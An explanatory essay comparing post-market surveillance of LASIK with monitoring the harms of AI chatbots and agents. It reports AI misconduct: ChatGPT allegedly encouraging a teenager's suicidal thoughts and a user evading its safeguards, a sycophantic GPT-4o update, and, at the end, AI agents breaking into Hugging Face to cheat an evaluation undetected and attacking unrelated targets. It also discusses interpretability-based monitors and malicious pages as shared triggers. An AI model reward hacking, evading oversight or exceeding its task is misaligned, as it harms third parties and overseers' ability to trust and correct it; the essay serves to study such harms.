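Lawsuits have drawn attention to individual users in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common signs of such crises were. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure the Australian Psychological Society used to convert the first two percentages into numbers of people.

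| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Users per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same person can appear in more than one row, so the numbers shouldn't be added together.

To produce such estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, had outside mental health experts review the guides, and used an automated system to flag conversations that seemed to match. The company acknowledges that the results depend on precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are cases) and recall (another name for sensitivity), but its announcement gives neither figure.

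Small errors matter a great deal when the signs are this rare. Suppose that 50 users in 100,000 show real signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system detects 40 of them but also flags 30 others by mistake. It would flag 70 users, or 0.07%, and three in seven of those flags would be wrong, even though it classified more than 99.9% of users correctly. Wrongly flagging one user in 1,400 could produce the whole 0.07% without a single real case. The system could also miss many people who are seriously ill but don't reveal it to a chatbot.

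Some users who show these signs may have been ill already and come to ChatGPT for help, so even a perfect count of the signs would not be a count of harms. The estimates are still useful because they show that the groups of users showing them are large enough to study.

OpenAI also reports that its new model handled such conversations better, but the size of the improvement depends on the grader and the comparison model. On a set of difficult mental health conversations, automated graders rated 92% of the new model's responses as meeting the company's standards, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so there is no undisputed standard against which to check an automated grader.

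AI companies don't yet count the same things. OpenAI's figures are shares of weekly users, while Sharma and colleagues' rate of severe risk to Claude users' beliefs is a share of conversations. Zeiss and Alcon both used the PROWL questionnaire, so their results are easier to compare. A common questionnaire for chatbot users would make AI companies' results easier to compare too.

### Keeping the list of harms up to date

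To find a new kind of harm, a company needs to let people describe problems in their own words, and have somebody read the descriptions that fit no existing category. A thumbs-down button isn't enough, because it records that a user disliked a response but not why. The company should also accept complaints from people who don't use the product. If a chatbot has encouraged someone's delusions, that person may think it is helping, and a relative may be the first to see the harm. Relatives spoke for several of the patients at the LASIK hearing.

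To find out how common a harm is, researchers would have to turn the complaints into survey questions and ask a random sample of users, including people with no complaint. For an AI companion, they could ask about sleep, time spent with friends, or decisions users later regretted. If a problem affects 5% of users, about 1,800 answers would be enough to estimate its frequency to within one percentage point. A sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one person with a problem that affects one in 1,000 users. Both figures hold only if the people who answer are typical of those who don't, and Hagele's survey shows how doubtful that can be.

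Researchers should also ask the questions before people start using the product. If Alcon had surveyed patients only at 12 months, the 35% with visual symptoms would have looked like a failure. More than a billion people already use AI, so it is too late to survey most of them before they start, but a company could still survey new users when they sign up and existing users before a major update. An outside organisation should collect the answers, because users may be reluctant to criticise a chatbot they are attached to, just as patients are reluctant to disappoint their surgeon.

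The list of harms also needs regular revision, because people find new uses for a product. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. LASIK's regulators took much longer, and the PROWL results appeared in 2017, more than 18 years after the FDA approved the first laser for the operation.

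A longer list of questions will produce more false alarms. If researchers ask 40 questions and use the usual 5% threshold for each, about two will suggest a harm by chance when the product causes none. Researchers can check by asking a new sample the same questions before treating the result as a signal. They should also keep the old questions unchanged when they add new ones, or they won't know whether a problem has become more common or they are only measuring it differently.

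## Deciding whether the product caused the harm, and acting on it

A signal doesn't establish that the product caused the harm. Keratoconus could also explain ectasia after LASIK, since many patients are not much older than the age at which that disease usually emerges. A cornea that begins to bulge three years after the operation might have bulged without surgery.

### Would the cornea have failed without surgery?

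Seiler's 1998 report called the condition "iatrogenic", meaning caused by medical treatment. Some researchers now think this is the wrong word. They cite a man with a normal map before surgery and no family history of eye disease, who had LASIK in one eye and developed ectasia in both within 20 months. Surgery can't have weakened the untreated eye, so he was probably going to develop keratoconus anyway. They also point out that estimates of keratoconus rose from 50 people per 100,000 in 1998 to 86 in 2019, so surgeons may have operated on more people with the disease than anyone realised.

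The man's case is good evidence that he was susceptible, but it doesn't show that surgery made no difference to the treated eye. The case of the woman described earlier suggests that surgery can make a difference, because her left eye failed after LASIK while her untreated right eye only looked suspicious. Patients with only one treated eye are useful because both eyes have the same genes and age. If surgery had no effect, the treated eye should fail first in about half of these patients, and the chance of it failing first in five patients in a row would be 1 in 32. But doctors tend to publish striking cases, and a surgeon who treats only one eye may choose the more short-sighted one, which could already be more diseased.

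Comparing LASIK patients with the general population doesn't settle the question either. Optical Express found ectasia in 146 of about 185,000 patients, whose surgery was seven and a half years earlier on average. Danish doctors diagnosed keratoconus in 3.8 people per 100,000 in 2011, and at that rate we would expect about 53 new cases among as many people over the same period. At the rate reported for British Asians in 2001, 32 per 100,000 a year, we would expect about 440. The 146 cases fall between these two figures, so the answer depends on which population the patients resemble. The patients also differed from both populations because surgeons had already turned away people with obvious disease.

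Comparing LASIK with photorefractive keratectomy (PRK) is more informative. In PRK, the surgeon removes the cornea's thin outer layer and applies the laser to the surface without cutting a flap. Pooled reports from around the world suggest that ectasia follows about 0.09% of LASIK operations and 0.02% of PRK operations in patients with no known risk factor. If these cases were only keratoconus that would have appeared without surgery, similar patients should develop ectasia equally often after either operation.

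These estimates are rough. Researchers have published only 57 cases after PRK since 2000, and nobody counts the operations worldwide, so the PRK rate depends on an assumption that 15% of laser procedures are PRK. If the true share is 25%, LASIK's rate is about eight times PRK's, not 4.5 times. Differences between the patients also bias the comparison in both directions. PRK patients tend to need weaker corrections, which remove less tissue, but surgeons choose PRK for people whose corneas are too thin for LASIK.

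Taken at face value, the two rates imply that 78% of the ectasia after LASIK would not have appeared in the same period after PRK. This figure estimates the extra harm from choosing LASIK over PRK. PRK also removes tissue, so the figure leaves out any harm the two operations share. It also doesn't separate corneas that would never have failed from those that would have failed ten years later. The FDA's 2022 draft guide for patients allows for the second possibility, warning that LASIK may speed up undiagnosed keratoconus. Speeding it up is still a harm, especially since keratoconus often stops progressing by about the age of 40, and a cornea that reaches that age intact may never fail.

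Surgery therefore probably contributes to most cases, though often the cornea was already susceptible. Calling these cases "iatrogenic" is fair if the word means that the operation contributed, without ruling out the patient's own disease as another cause.

The best evidence on whether LASIK causes ectasia would come from following people whom surgeons had refused. At the Moran Eye Center, 5.8% of eyes with suspicious corneal maps developed ectasia within about four years of LASIK. If the rate in similar eyes without surgery were half that, the operation would have doubled the risk. Researchers would need nearly 800 eyes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a few large clinics could feasibly provide that many.

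### Why case-control studies can't give a patient's risk

Chan's study compared failed eyes with healthy ones, a design called a case-control study. This design is efficient for a rare harm because researchers don't have to follow 100,000 patients to find 55 failures. But they choose how many healthy eyes to include, so the proportion of failures in the sample doesn't show how common failure is among patients.

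Suppose that 40 of 100 failed eyes have a skewed map, compared with 10 of 100 healthy ones. In this sample, 80% of the eyes with skewed maps (40 of 50) failed. If the researchers had included 1,000 healthy eyes instead, 100 of those would have skewed maps, and the figure would fall to 29% (40 of 140). The odds ratio is 6 in both cases: (40 × 90) ÷ (10 × 60) and (40 × 900) ÷ (100 × 60). We need the overall rate from a cohort to convert the odds ratio into a risk for a patient. At the Optical Express rate of 0.055%, the risk is about 0.22% for an eye with a skewed map and about 0.04% for one without.

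These studies also can't show whether LASIK causes ectasia, because every eye in them had LASIK. They help surgeons decide whom to refuse, but a regulator deciding whether LASIK is the cause needs a comparison with people who didn't have the surgery.

### The possible responses

A regulator can act before it has proof, because some responses do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. The table lists four responses, from mildest to most severe, and how far each was used for LASIK.

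| Response | Use for LASIK |
| --- | --- |
| Warn patients and surgeons | Labels came to list ectasia as a risk. The FDA proposed much fuller warnings in 2022. |
| Change the criteria for treatment | Surgeons adopted risk scores and better scanners. Labels rule out keratoconus and beds under 250 microns. |
| Restrict sale or use | The FDA has not made the sale of lasers conditional on how clinics inform patients. |
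| Withdraw the product | The 2008 panel rejected a moratorium, and LASIK lasers remain approved. |

In January 2011 one critic, Morris Waxler, petitioned the FDA to withdraw its approval of all LASIK lasers. He had been in charge of the FDA branch that reviewed them in the 1990s, and he argued that manufacturers and clinics had withheld information about injuries.

Surgeons could switch from the ASR hip to a safer make, but they had no safer make of laser for LASIK, so withdrawing one make would have done little about ectasia. Ending LASIK would have prevented more cases, but most patients would have lost an operation that worked for them, or had PRK, which hurts more and takes longer to heal. Changing the criteria for who could have LASIK was the most sensible response to ectasia, and surgeons largely did it themselves. Changing the criteria does much less to prevent dry eye, halos and chronic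 pain, which are harder to predict, so patients have to rely more on warnings.

### The dispute over the 2022 draft label

In July 2022 the FDA published draft recommendations for what laser manufacturers should tell patients. It explained that some patients were not receiving or not understanding information about the risks. The most contentious part was a checklist that patients would initial section by section and sign before surgery, and that the surgeon would also sign.

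The checklist describes glasses, contact lenses and other operations as alternatives. It tells patients that the laser vaporises part of the cornea, that the cornea will never be as strong again, and that cut nerves may not fully recover. It also gives estimates of how many people have problems afterwards.

| Time after surgery | Problem | Estimate in the checklist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 week | Dry-eye symptoms | Up to 85% |
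| 6 months | Dry-eye symptoms | Up to 27% |
| 6 months | Glare, halos, starbursts or double images | About 41% |
| 6 months | Very or extremely bothersome symptoms | Around 4% |
| 5 years | Daily eye drops for dryness | Around 17% |
| 5 years | Moderate or a lot of difficulty driving at night | Around 8% |
| 5 years | Severe, constant pain | Less than 0.8% |

The checklist's section on long-term risks omits ectasia, the operation's most serious structural complication, so a patient could initial every line without learning its name. The fuller text for patients describes ectasia as an uncommon complication that sometimes requires a corneal transplant, but gives no rate.

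The FDA extended the deadline for comments to 25 November 2022 because several groups had asked for more time (FDA, 2022). The law firm WSGR counted more than 650 comments, which ranged from support to demands for withdrawal.

Harmed patients wanted others to hear about the risks before agreeing to surgery, as advocates had argued at the 2008 hearing. FOX 5 DC's *FDA weighs new guidance about risks of LASIK eye surgery* quotes a patient who had LASIK in January 2019 after a surgeon called them a perfect candidate. They became so sensitive to light that they had to sit in a dark room or wear a blindfold, and they had severe pain within a week. Almost four years later, they were still mildly sensitive to light. The timing makes LASIK a likely cause of the early symptoms, though one comment can't show how often this happens. Other patients wrote that they were satisfied.

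The American Optometric Association called the FDA's draft LASIK guidance "timely and beneficial" (Al-Faruque, 2022, *Industry groups challenge FDA’s LASIK guidance, call for withdrawal*). The association wanted the FDA to add pregnancy to the contraindications and asked whether it would issue similar guidance on PRK.

The American Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgery (ASCRS) asked the FDA to withdraw the draft. Its executive director, Steve Speares, told the Australian magazine Insight that the draft was "highly biased and misleading to potential patients". Vance Thompson, a South Dakota surgeon who had been an investigator in the second PROWL study, objected in an interview with Hillman (2022) that the draft dwelt on complications without giving success rates. He pointed out that nearly all the PROWL patients were satisfied with their vision. He agreed that patients must hear about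 rare, permanent side effects, but thought surgeons should explain them based on each patient's own examination.

The surgeons' objection to the 41% was reasonable. The checklist leaves out how many people had glare or halos before surgery, so a reader would naturally assume that LASIK caused every case. In Alcon's trial, such symptoms were more common before surgery than a year after it. A fair checklist would give the share of patients with symptoms before surgery, the share with symptoms a year after it, and the share who developed a new symptom. But the satisfaction rates that Thompson wanted to add would not show patients how likely they were to develop pain or halos.

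Some of the other objections were weaker. Critics complained that the FDA had relied on evidence from 2008 and 2009, but the agency also drew on the later PROWL studies. The Society for Excellence in Eyecare argued that the FDA had confused normal healing with nerve pain, and that nerve pain resolves with treatment, but some patients' pain persists despite treatment. The American Academy of Ophthalmology was more moderate, agreeing that the draft covered the right topics but saying that it lacked depth and good evidence for several of its statements.

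### Who should inform the patient

The dispute was also about the FDA's authority. Two trade associations of device makers, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, argued that obtaining a patient's consent is the surgeon's job and that the FDA may not regulate the practice of medicine. Kentucky's attorney general, Daniel Cameron, added that consent is a matter for state law. He warned that a recommendation could become a requirement, as had happened with breast implants. The FDA recommended a similar checklist for breast implants in 2020 and, after finalizing the guidance, restricted sales to clinics and doctors who used one.

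Shapiro (2022), in *Draft LASIK Guidance*, thought manufacturers could lawfully ignore the FDA's recommendations because guidance isn't binding and the agency had already approved the labels on existing lasers. He added that manufacturers would need the agency's approval to change those labels. That may overstate the difficulty, since the FDA suggested they could use a procedure for safety improvements that lets a company make a change before the agency approves it.

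As of December 2026, the guidance still seems to be a draft. It was not among the planned publications in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2024(FY2024)*, nor on any of the three lists in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, which include documents the agency has only begun to develop. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include those two subjects. The FDA aims to finalise, withdraw, replace or reopen every draft within five years of the end of its comment period, so the deadline for the LASIK draft is November 2027. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* reports that the agency had done so within three years for 14 of the 15 drafts from fiscal 2022. It doesn't name the exception, which may be the LASIK draft.

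The draft may have had some effect anyway. The FDA said it would include its recommendations in the labels of new lasers, and its summary for Alcon's laser repeats the draft's wording on psychological harm. Patients treated with older lasers may never see the new wording.

As BioWorld noted, the draft came nearly a decade and a half after the hearing in April 2008. Research explains part of the delay, but the last PROWL study ended eight years before the draft. The FDA can act faster on drugs, partly because in 2007 Congress gave it the power to order changes to their safety labels. In July 2024 researchers linked semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, to a rare loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. In November 2026, 28 months later, the FDA (2026) required a warning on the whole class of drugs, while still describing the increase in risk as "potential".

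### Testing whether an AI system caused a harm

Unlike surgeons, AI developers can investigate a harm by putting the same model in the same situation again. Suppose a chatbot advised a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. If the company kept the conversation, engineers can restore the model version, its standing instructions, the user's saved memories and every message up to that point, and generate 1,000 new replies. If 200 of them give the same advice, the product was prone to fail in that situation. If only one does, the user got a rare bad reply, but other users will get them too.

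The engineers can then change one thing at a time. If turning off the saved memories cuts the bad replies from 200 to 10, the memories were a major cause. This works only if the company still has all the inputs, including any web pages the model read. Replay also becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on, because the user was responding to what the chatbot had said, and if the third reply changes, nobody knows what the user would have written next.

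A company can test whether an update made a model worse by giving the same conversations to the old and new versions and counting the bad replies from each. But this may not show which change in the update was responsible. The sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own.

Both methods can establish why a model gave a reply, but not how the reply affected the person who read it. To find that out, the company could withhold a feature from randomly chosen users and compare their outcomes with those of users who have it. Suppose a memory feature doubles the yearly risk of a mental health crisis from one user in 2,000 to one in 1,000. A trial would need about 47,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. That is a small number for a large chatbot company, but the researchers would have to learn about the crises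 from surveys or medical records, with the users' consent.

Slow harms are hard to measure even with a randomised trial. If half of the people without the feature got it from a competitor instead, the difference between the groups would halve, and the trial would need about 220,000 users in each. The company might also replace the model several times over three years, so the result would apply to a mixture of products that no longer existed. If one person grew more isolated over those three years, the company couldn't rerun them with a different chatbot to see whether the outcome would change.

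### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Courts have begun to face these questions in individual cases. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and Google, which had close ties to it. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. The companies contested her claims, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the product had caused Setzer's death.

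Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that over several months ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. The company said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he evaded its safeguards in breach of the terms of use.

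As in the dispute over ectasia, one side blames the exposure and the other blames a vulnerability that came first. Both can be right, and California's courts generally ask whether something was a substantial factor in a harm, so it need not be the only cause. Replaying the conversations could show how readily the model gave the replies the parents complain about and whether another version would have given better ones, but not what Adam Raine would have done if he had received better replies.

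Companies can act before a court decides. In November 2025, while the Garcia case was still open, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

### How quickly a company can withdraw a model

A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone within hours. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Restoring an earlier version works only if the company has kept a safe one, and users may object to the change. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days.

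Rolling back a model also doesn't undo the harm it has already done. If a model has been writing programs with a security flaw, the company can correct the model, but its customers must still find and repair the programs. If a chatbot has persuaded someone to distrust their family, changing the software doesn't restore that trust, just as a cornea doesn't regain its strength when a clinic stops offering LASIK.

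A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has released them. It can remove the download page, publish a corrected version and warn people, and hosting services can stop running the old version. But anyone with a copy can keep using, altering and sharing it. A laser manufacturer at least knows where it delivered its machines. Because release is irreversible, a developer should require stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before offering the same model as a service it can switch off.

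### Who can order a withdrawal

A company may be unwilling to withdraw a popular product, so it matters whether anyone can force it to. The table shows the main powers as of December 2026.

| Product | Who can order its withdrawal | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LASIK laser in the US | The FDA, through a recall order or by withdrawing approval | A recall order requires a reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
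| High-risk AI system in the EU | National market surveillance authorities | The rules for these systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
| General-purpose AI model in the EU | The European Commission, since August 2026 | An order can't retrieve downloaded copies |
| Frontier model in California or New York | Nobody, under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Both laws rely on fines |

Under the EU's AI Act, a national authority that finds a system both risky and in breach of the rules can require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system, which suits software better than asking for its return.

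In the United States, a state's attorney general could still ask a court to stop a harmful practice under general consumer protection law. California's SB 243 also lets people seek a court order if they are injured by an operator's violation of its companion chatbot rules. Either route could take months, and whoever brings the case would have to persuade a judge of a causal link that the company is best placed to investigate.

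### Setting the trigger in advance

Companies and regulators should decide what evidence they will act on before they see any. Once reports arrive, a company has revenue to protect and can always ask for more data. The ASR resurfacing hip stayed on sale in Australia for more than two years after the registry warned the regulator. Alcon's trial had limits on harm fixed in advance, and a product in general use could have them too.

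How certain we need to be before acting should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose a chatbot feature, if harmful, causes 100 serious injuries a year, and removing it would cause 20 equally serious ones among people it helps. Removal then prevents more harm than it causes, on average, if the probability that the feature is harmful is above 20%. A warning causes less harm than removal, so it can be justified at a much lower probability.

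The company then has to turn this into a number of cases. Suppose it follows 500,000 users of a new feature, and two in every 100,000 would have a certain kind of crisis each month without the feature. It should expect about ten cases a month. If cases occur independently, the number will vary by chance as follows.

| Cases in a month | Chance if the feature is harmless | Chance if it doubles the risk | Action agreed in advance |
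| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 or more | 4.9% | 84% | Stop adding users; replay the conversations and have clinicians review the cases within a week |
| 21 or more | 0.16% | 44% | Turn the feature off for a random half of users the same day |

The lower threshold would have about a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a typical year, which is acceptable because an alarm leads only to a pause and a review. The higher threshold would have only about a 2% chance of a false alarm in a year, and would still have an 83% chance of catching a doubled risk within three months. Turning the feature off for half of the users limits the harm while testing whether the feature caused the crises. If the crises are deaths, the company should turn it off for everyone, even though it will learn less.

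The FDA could have set a similar trigger for LASIK in 1998. It could have required manufacturers to follow 10,000 eyes for seven years and tolerated ectasia in one per 1,000, or about ten cases in all. Sixteen cases would have prompted a review. At the rate later found in Rome, about 57 of those eyes would have developed ectasia.

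## Where the comparison with AI systems fails, and where AI is easier to monitor

Surveillance can work for LASIK partly because of five facts about the operation. Doctors know roughly how it weakens the cornea. The operation doesn't change once it has been done. One patient's cornea failing doesn't cause another's to fail. Each failure harms only the person who had surgery, and the laser works the same way whether or not anyone is watching. These facts hold only partly or not at all for AI systems, but AI has other features that make it much easier to monitor than an eye.

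### Proposals to oversee AI like drugs and devices

Since at least 2023, researchers have debated whether to regulate AI like medicine, usually comparing it with drugs or medical devices in general. That year Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked the US Congress for an FDA-like regime for AI products released on a large scale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from a British research body, examined what such a regime could mean for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The FDA approves a manufacturer's trial plan before the trial starts, whereas AI developers mostly design their own tests. *Safe before sale* also argues that a regulator has to consider where people will use a model, how competent those users are and whether the people it affects can avoid it.

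Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), two of whom also worked on that paper, argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that no test before release can fully predict a model's effects, because these depend on how people use it. They want governments to monitor models after release by linking information about which industries use a model, what people do with it, and what harm follows. The FDA does something similar when it combines doctors' reports about a drug with data on the whole population. They suggest asking companies for figures such as the volume of use in each industry, which would supply the denominators that AI incident databases lack. Companies may resist, because competitors could use the same figures to find gaps in the market.

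Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful about approval regulation for AI, which they define as a system in which the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may go ahead. Needing approval gives a company a reason to test properly, and expecting to need it for the next product gives it a reason to behave well in the meantime. This works for drugs because the regulator can define the product, knows who makes it, knows which harms to measure and can see when a trial is under way. They think the most capable AI models meet these conditions poorly, but say that this could change and that they have not shown the approach to be impossible.

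They also show that medicine is a weaker model after approval than before it. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reaches a similar judgement about AI-enabled medical devices. It rates the FDA as the most accountable of the regulators it compares, because the agency can order recalls and withdraw approval, but finds that the FDA is better at reviewing devices before approval than at monitoring them afterwards.

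Part of the disagreement is about which product to regulate. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research organisation, thinks the FDA's approach fits best where an AI product has a definite use, but may be unworkable for foundation models. That seems right for testing. A regulator can measure how often a program misses tumours, but has no comparable measure for a model that writes legal letters, software and bedtime stories. The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave foundation models unregulated, because a fault in one can reach every product built on it.

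A later comparison, *Beyond Training* (2026), considers drug surveillance, bank transaction checks and aviation incident reporting as models for monitoring AI in use. It concludes that none fits completely. Drug surveillance does, however, deal with a similar spread of risk, in which most harms are minor and a few need a rapid response.

### How well anyone understands the mechanism

Surgeons can't predict which corneas will fail, but they know that LASIK removes tissue that was carrying a load. This gave them reason to measure the cornea's shape, worry about thin beds of remaining tissue and expect damage to develop slowly. Much of what they learn from one laser also applies to the next, because every laser removes tissue from the same place.

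Nobody has a comparable account of a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that engineers didn't choose individually. Interpretability research tries to explain how those numbers produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of a full explanation, which has proved difficult, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

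Partial tools are making faster progress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it works, into text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the numbers accurately, which tends to make the descriptions informative. It doesn't reward them for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They used the tool to investigate Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it.

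Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in its live products, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. This is like a surgeon having a useful scanner but no complete theory of the cornea. A monitor can detect a pattern that researchers have already linked to bad behaviour, but it may miss a kind of failure nobody has studied.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about a full explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that researchers can now understand most individual neurons (the small units that make up a network) in models with up to trillions of parameters. In the last layer of an early image model, almost no neurons made sense on their own, but after ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer did. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right,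 knowing what each neuron responds to falls short of predicting what the whole network will do with an unfamiliar request.

Even a complete account of the model would explain only part of many harms. Whether a chatbot's flattery persuades someone to stop taking a medicine also depends on that person. Similarly, a complete description of the laser would not be enough to predict which eyes it would harm.

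Researchers can measure a harm without knowing its mechanism. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a report on a workshop where participants often compared AI with drugs, points out that researchers can establish whether a drug works without understanding how. The same holds for a trial of a chatbot. But without knowing the mechanism, researchers have less idea which harms to look for, and less reason to think that a result for one model applies to its successor. Drug regulators know to check the liver, because so many drugs pass through it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI regulators have an equivalent list of things to check, and warn against assuming that the worst harm so far is the worst possible.

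### Products that change faster than harms appear

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Over the next 16 months it released at least three more models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. That is about one every five months, not counting smaller updates or changes to a model's standing instructions.

At Optical Express, ectasia appeared after 44.5 months on average. If a chatbot caused a harm that took as long to develop, the company would have released another eight or nine models by the time the average case appeared. Suppose people started using a model at a steady rate over its five months in service, and the harm followed the exponential distribution used for ectasia. Only about 5% of the eventual cases would have appeared by the time the company replaced the model. The rest would appear in people who had since used other models, and nobody could easily tell which model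 was responsible.

Researchers could treat every version of an AI model as a separate product, but then none would have a long record. Pooling the versions is reasonable only if they carry similar risks. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators can combine the experiences of thousands of patients with the same hip implant because the implants are alike. AI models are harder to group because customers also alter them, by training them further or connecting them to other software. The FDA could draw on experience with earlier lasers when it reviewed Alcon's. To make a similar argument, an AI company would need to show that whatever caused a harm in the old model was absent from the new one, or at least no more common, which again requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

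For medical software, the FDA partly addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. According to *Beyond P-Values* (2026), the FDA's guidance doesn't specify how to measure safety over time. The paper proposes requiring manufacturers to show continually that certain measures stay within limits. One such measure is calibration. If a program is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk of disease will turn out to have it. This requirement would suit a program whose predictions doctors can soon check, but it would be much less useful for a harm that takes longer to appear than the product stays on the market.

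### Failures that share a cause

A badly calibrated laser could harm every LASIK patient a clinic treats that day, but it wouldn't affect patients elsewhere. Copies of an AI model are identical, and they often read the same web pages, depend on the same services and receive the same update, so one cause can make all of them fail together (correlated failure).

Suppose that a million copies of an AI agent are running and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any day. If the failures are independent, there will be about 100 every day. The company running them would soon notice. Even if it detected only one failure in 20, it would still see about five a day.

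Suppose instead that the copies never fail independently, but one shared trigger has the same one in 10,000 chance of occurring each day. The trigger could be a particular date, or a malicious web page that every copy reads. On almost all days, no copy fails, but when the trigger occurs, all one million fail at once.

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average failures a day | 100 | 100 |
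| Failures on most days | 80 to 120 | 0 |
| Failures on the worst day in 10,000 | About 140 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of a year without failures | Practically none | 96% |

An average can't distinguish the two cases, and a record without failures is poor evidence against the second. If failures were independent, a million copies running for a year would provide 365 million tests, and a year without failures would put the failure rate below about one in 120 million per copy per day, by the rule of three. But if the copies share a trigger, each day is a single test, however many copies are running. A year without failures then shows only that the trigger's daily chance is below 3/365, or about 0.8%. That limit is 82 times the one-in-10,000 chance in the example, and a trigger at that limit would occur three times a year on average. Confirming that the chance was below one in 10,000 would take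 30,000 days without failures, or 82 years. If the company replaced the model after five months, it would have about 150 days of evidence and a limit of 2% a day, and would have to start again with the new model.

Real failures will often fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a set of related cases is equivalent to with the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between them. If r is 1, two eyes count as one, as in the most cautious reading of Alcon's trial. For a million copies, a correlation of only 0.001 reduces the day's evidence to that of about 1,000 independent copies.

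This has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A staged release would have limited the damage because the update was the cause. Staging helps less against a trigger that arrives months later, when every customer has the new version. Using several different models for an important service would help more, as long as they didn't share a weakness.

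If a trigger would make every copy of an AI system fail, testers can find the problem by exposing a single copy to it, as long as they think of trying that trigger. They can easily change the clock, cut off a service or plant a malicious page. They can't try every possible trigger, so they should concentrate on events that would reach many copies at once.

Correlated errors can also do harm gradually. Stein and colleagues mention employers that use the same few systems to screen job applications. Suppose that ten employers use different programs, and each program independently rejects 10% of good applicants. A good applicant who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by every employer. If all ten use one program that always makes the same decision about the same applicant, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no employer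 would see anything unusual in its own records.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, makes the same point about the AI industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators examined banks one at a time and missed risks that were building up across all of them. Mehta proposes that AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security failures to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to specialists who could prepare defences. Companies would also agree in advance how to slow or stop if risks accumulated. The proposal is untested, but it addresses a weakness of the medical model, in which a regulator mostly reviews each product separately.

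### Harm to people who never used the product

A LASIK patient chooses the operation, signs a consent form and bears nearly all the physical harm if it fails. But some AI failures harm people who neither chose to use the system nor consented to its risks.

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was running worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they also attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. He says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, and that similar but less severe incidents have occurred at other companies, including his own.

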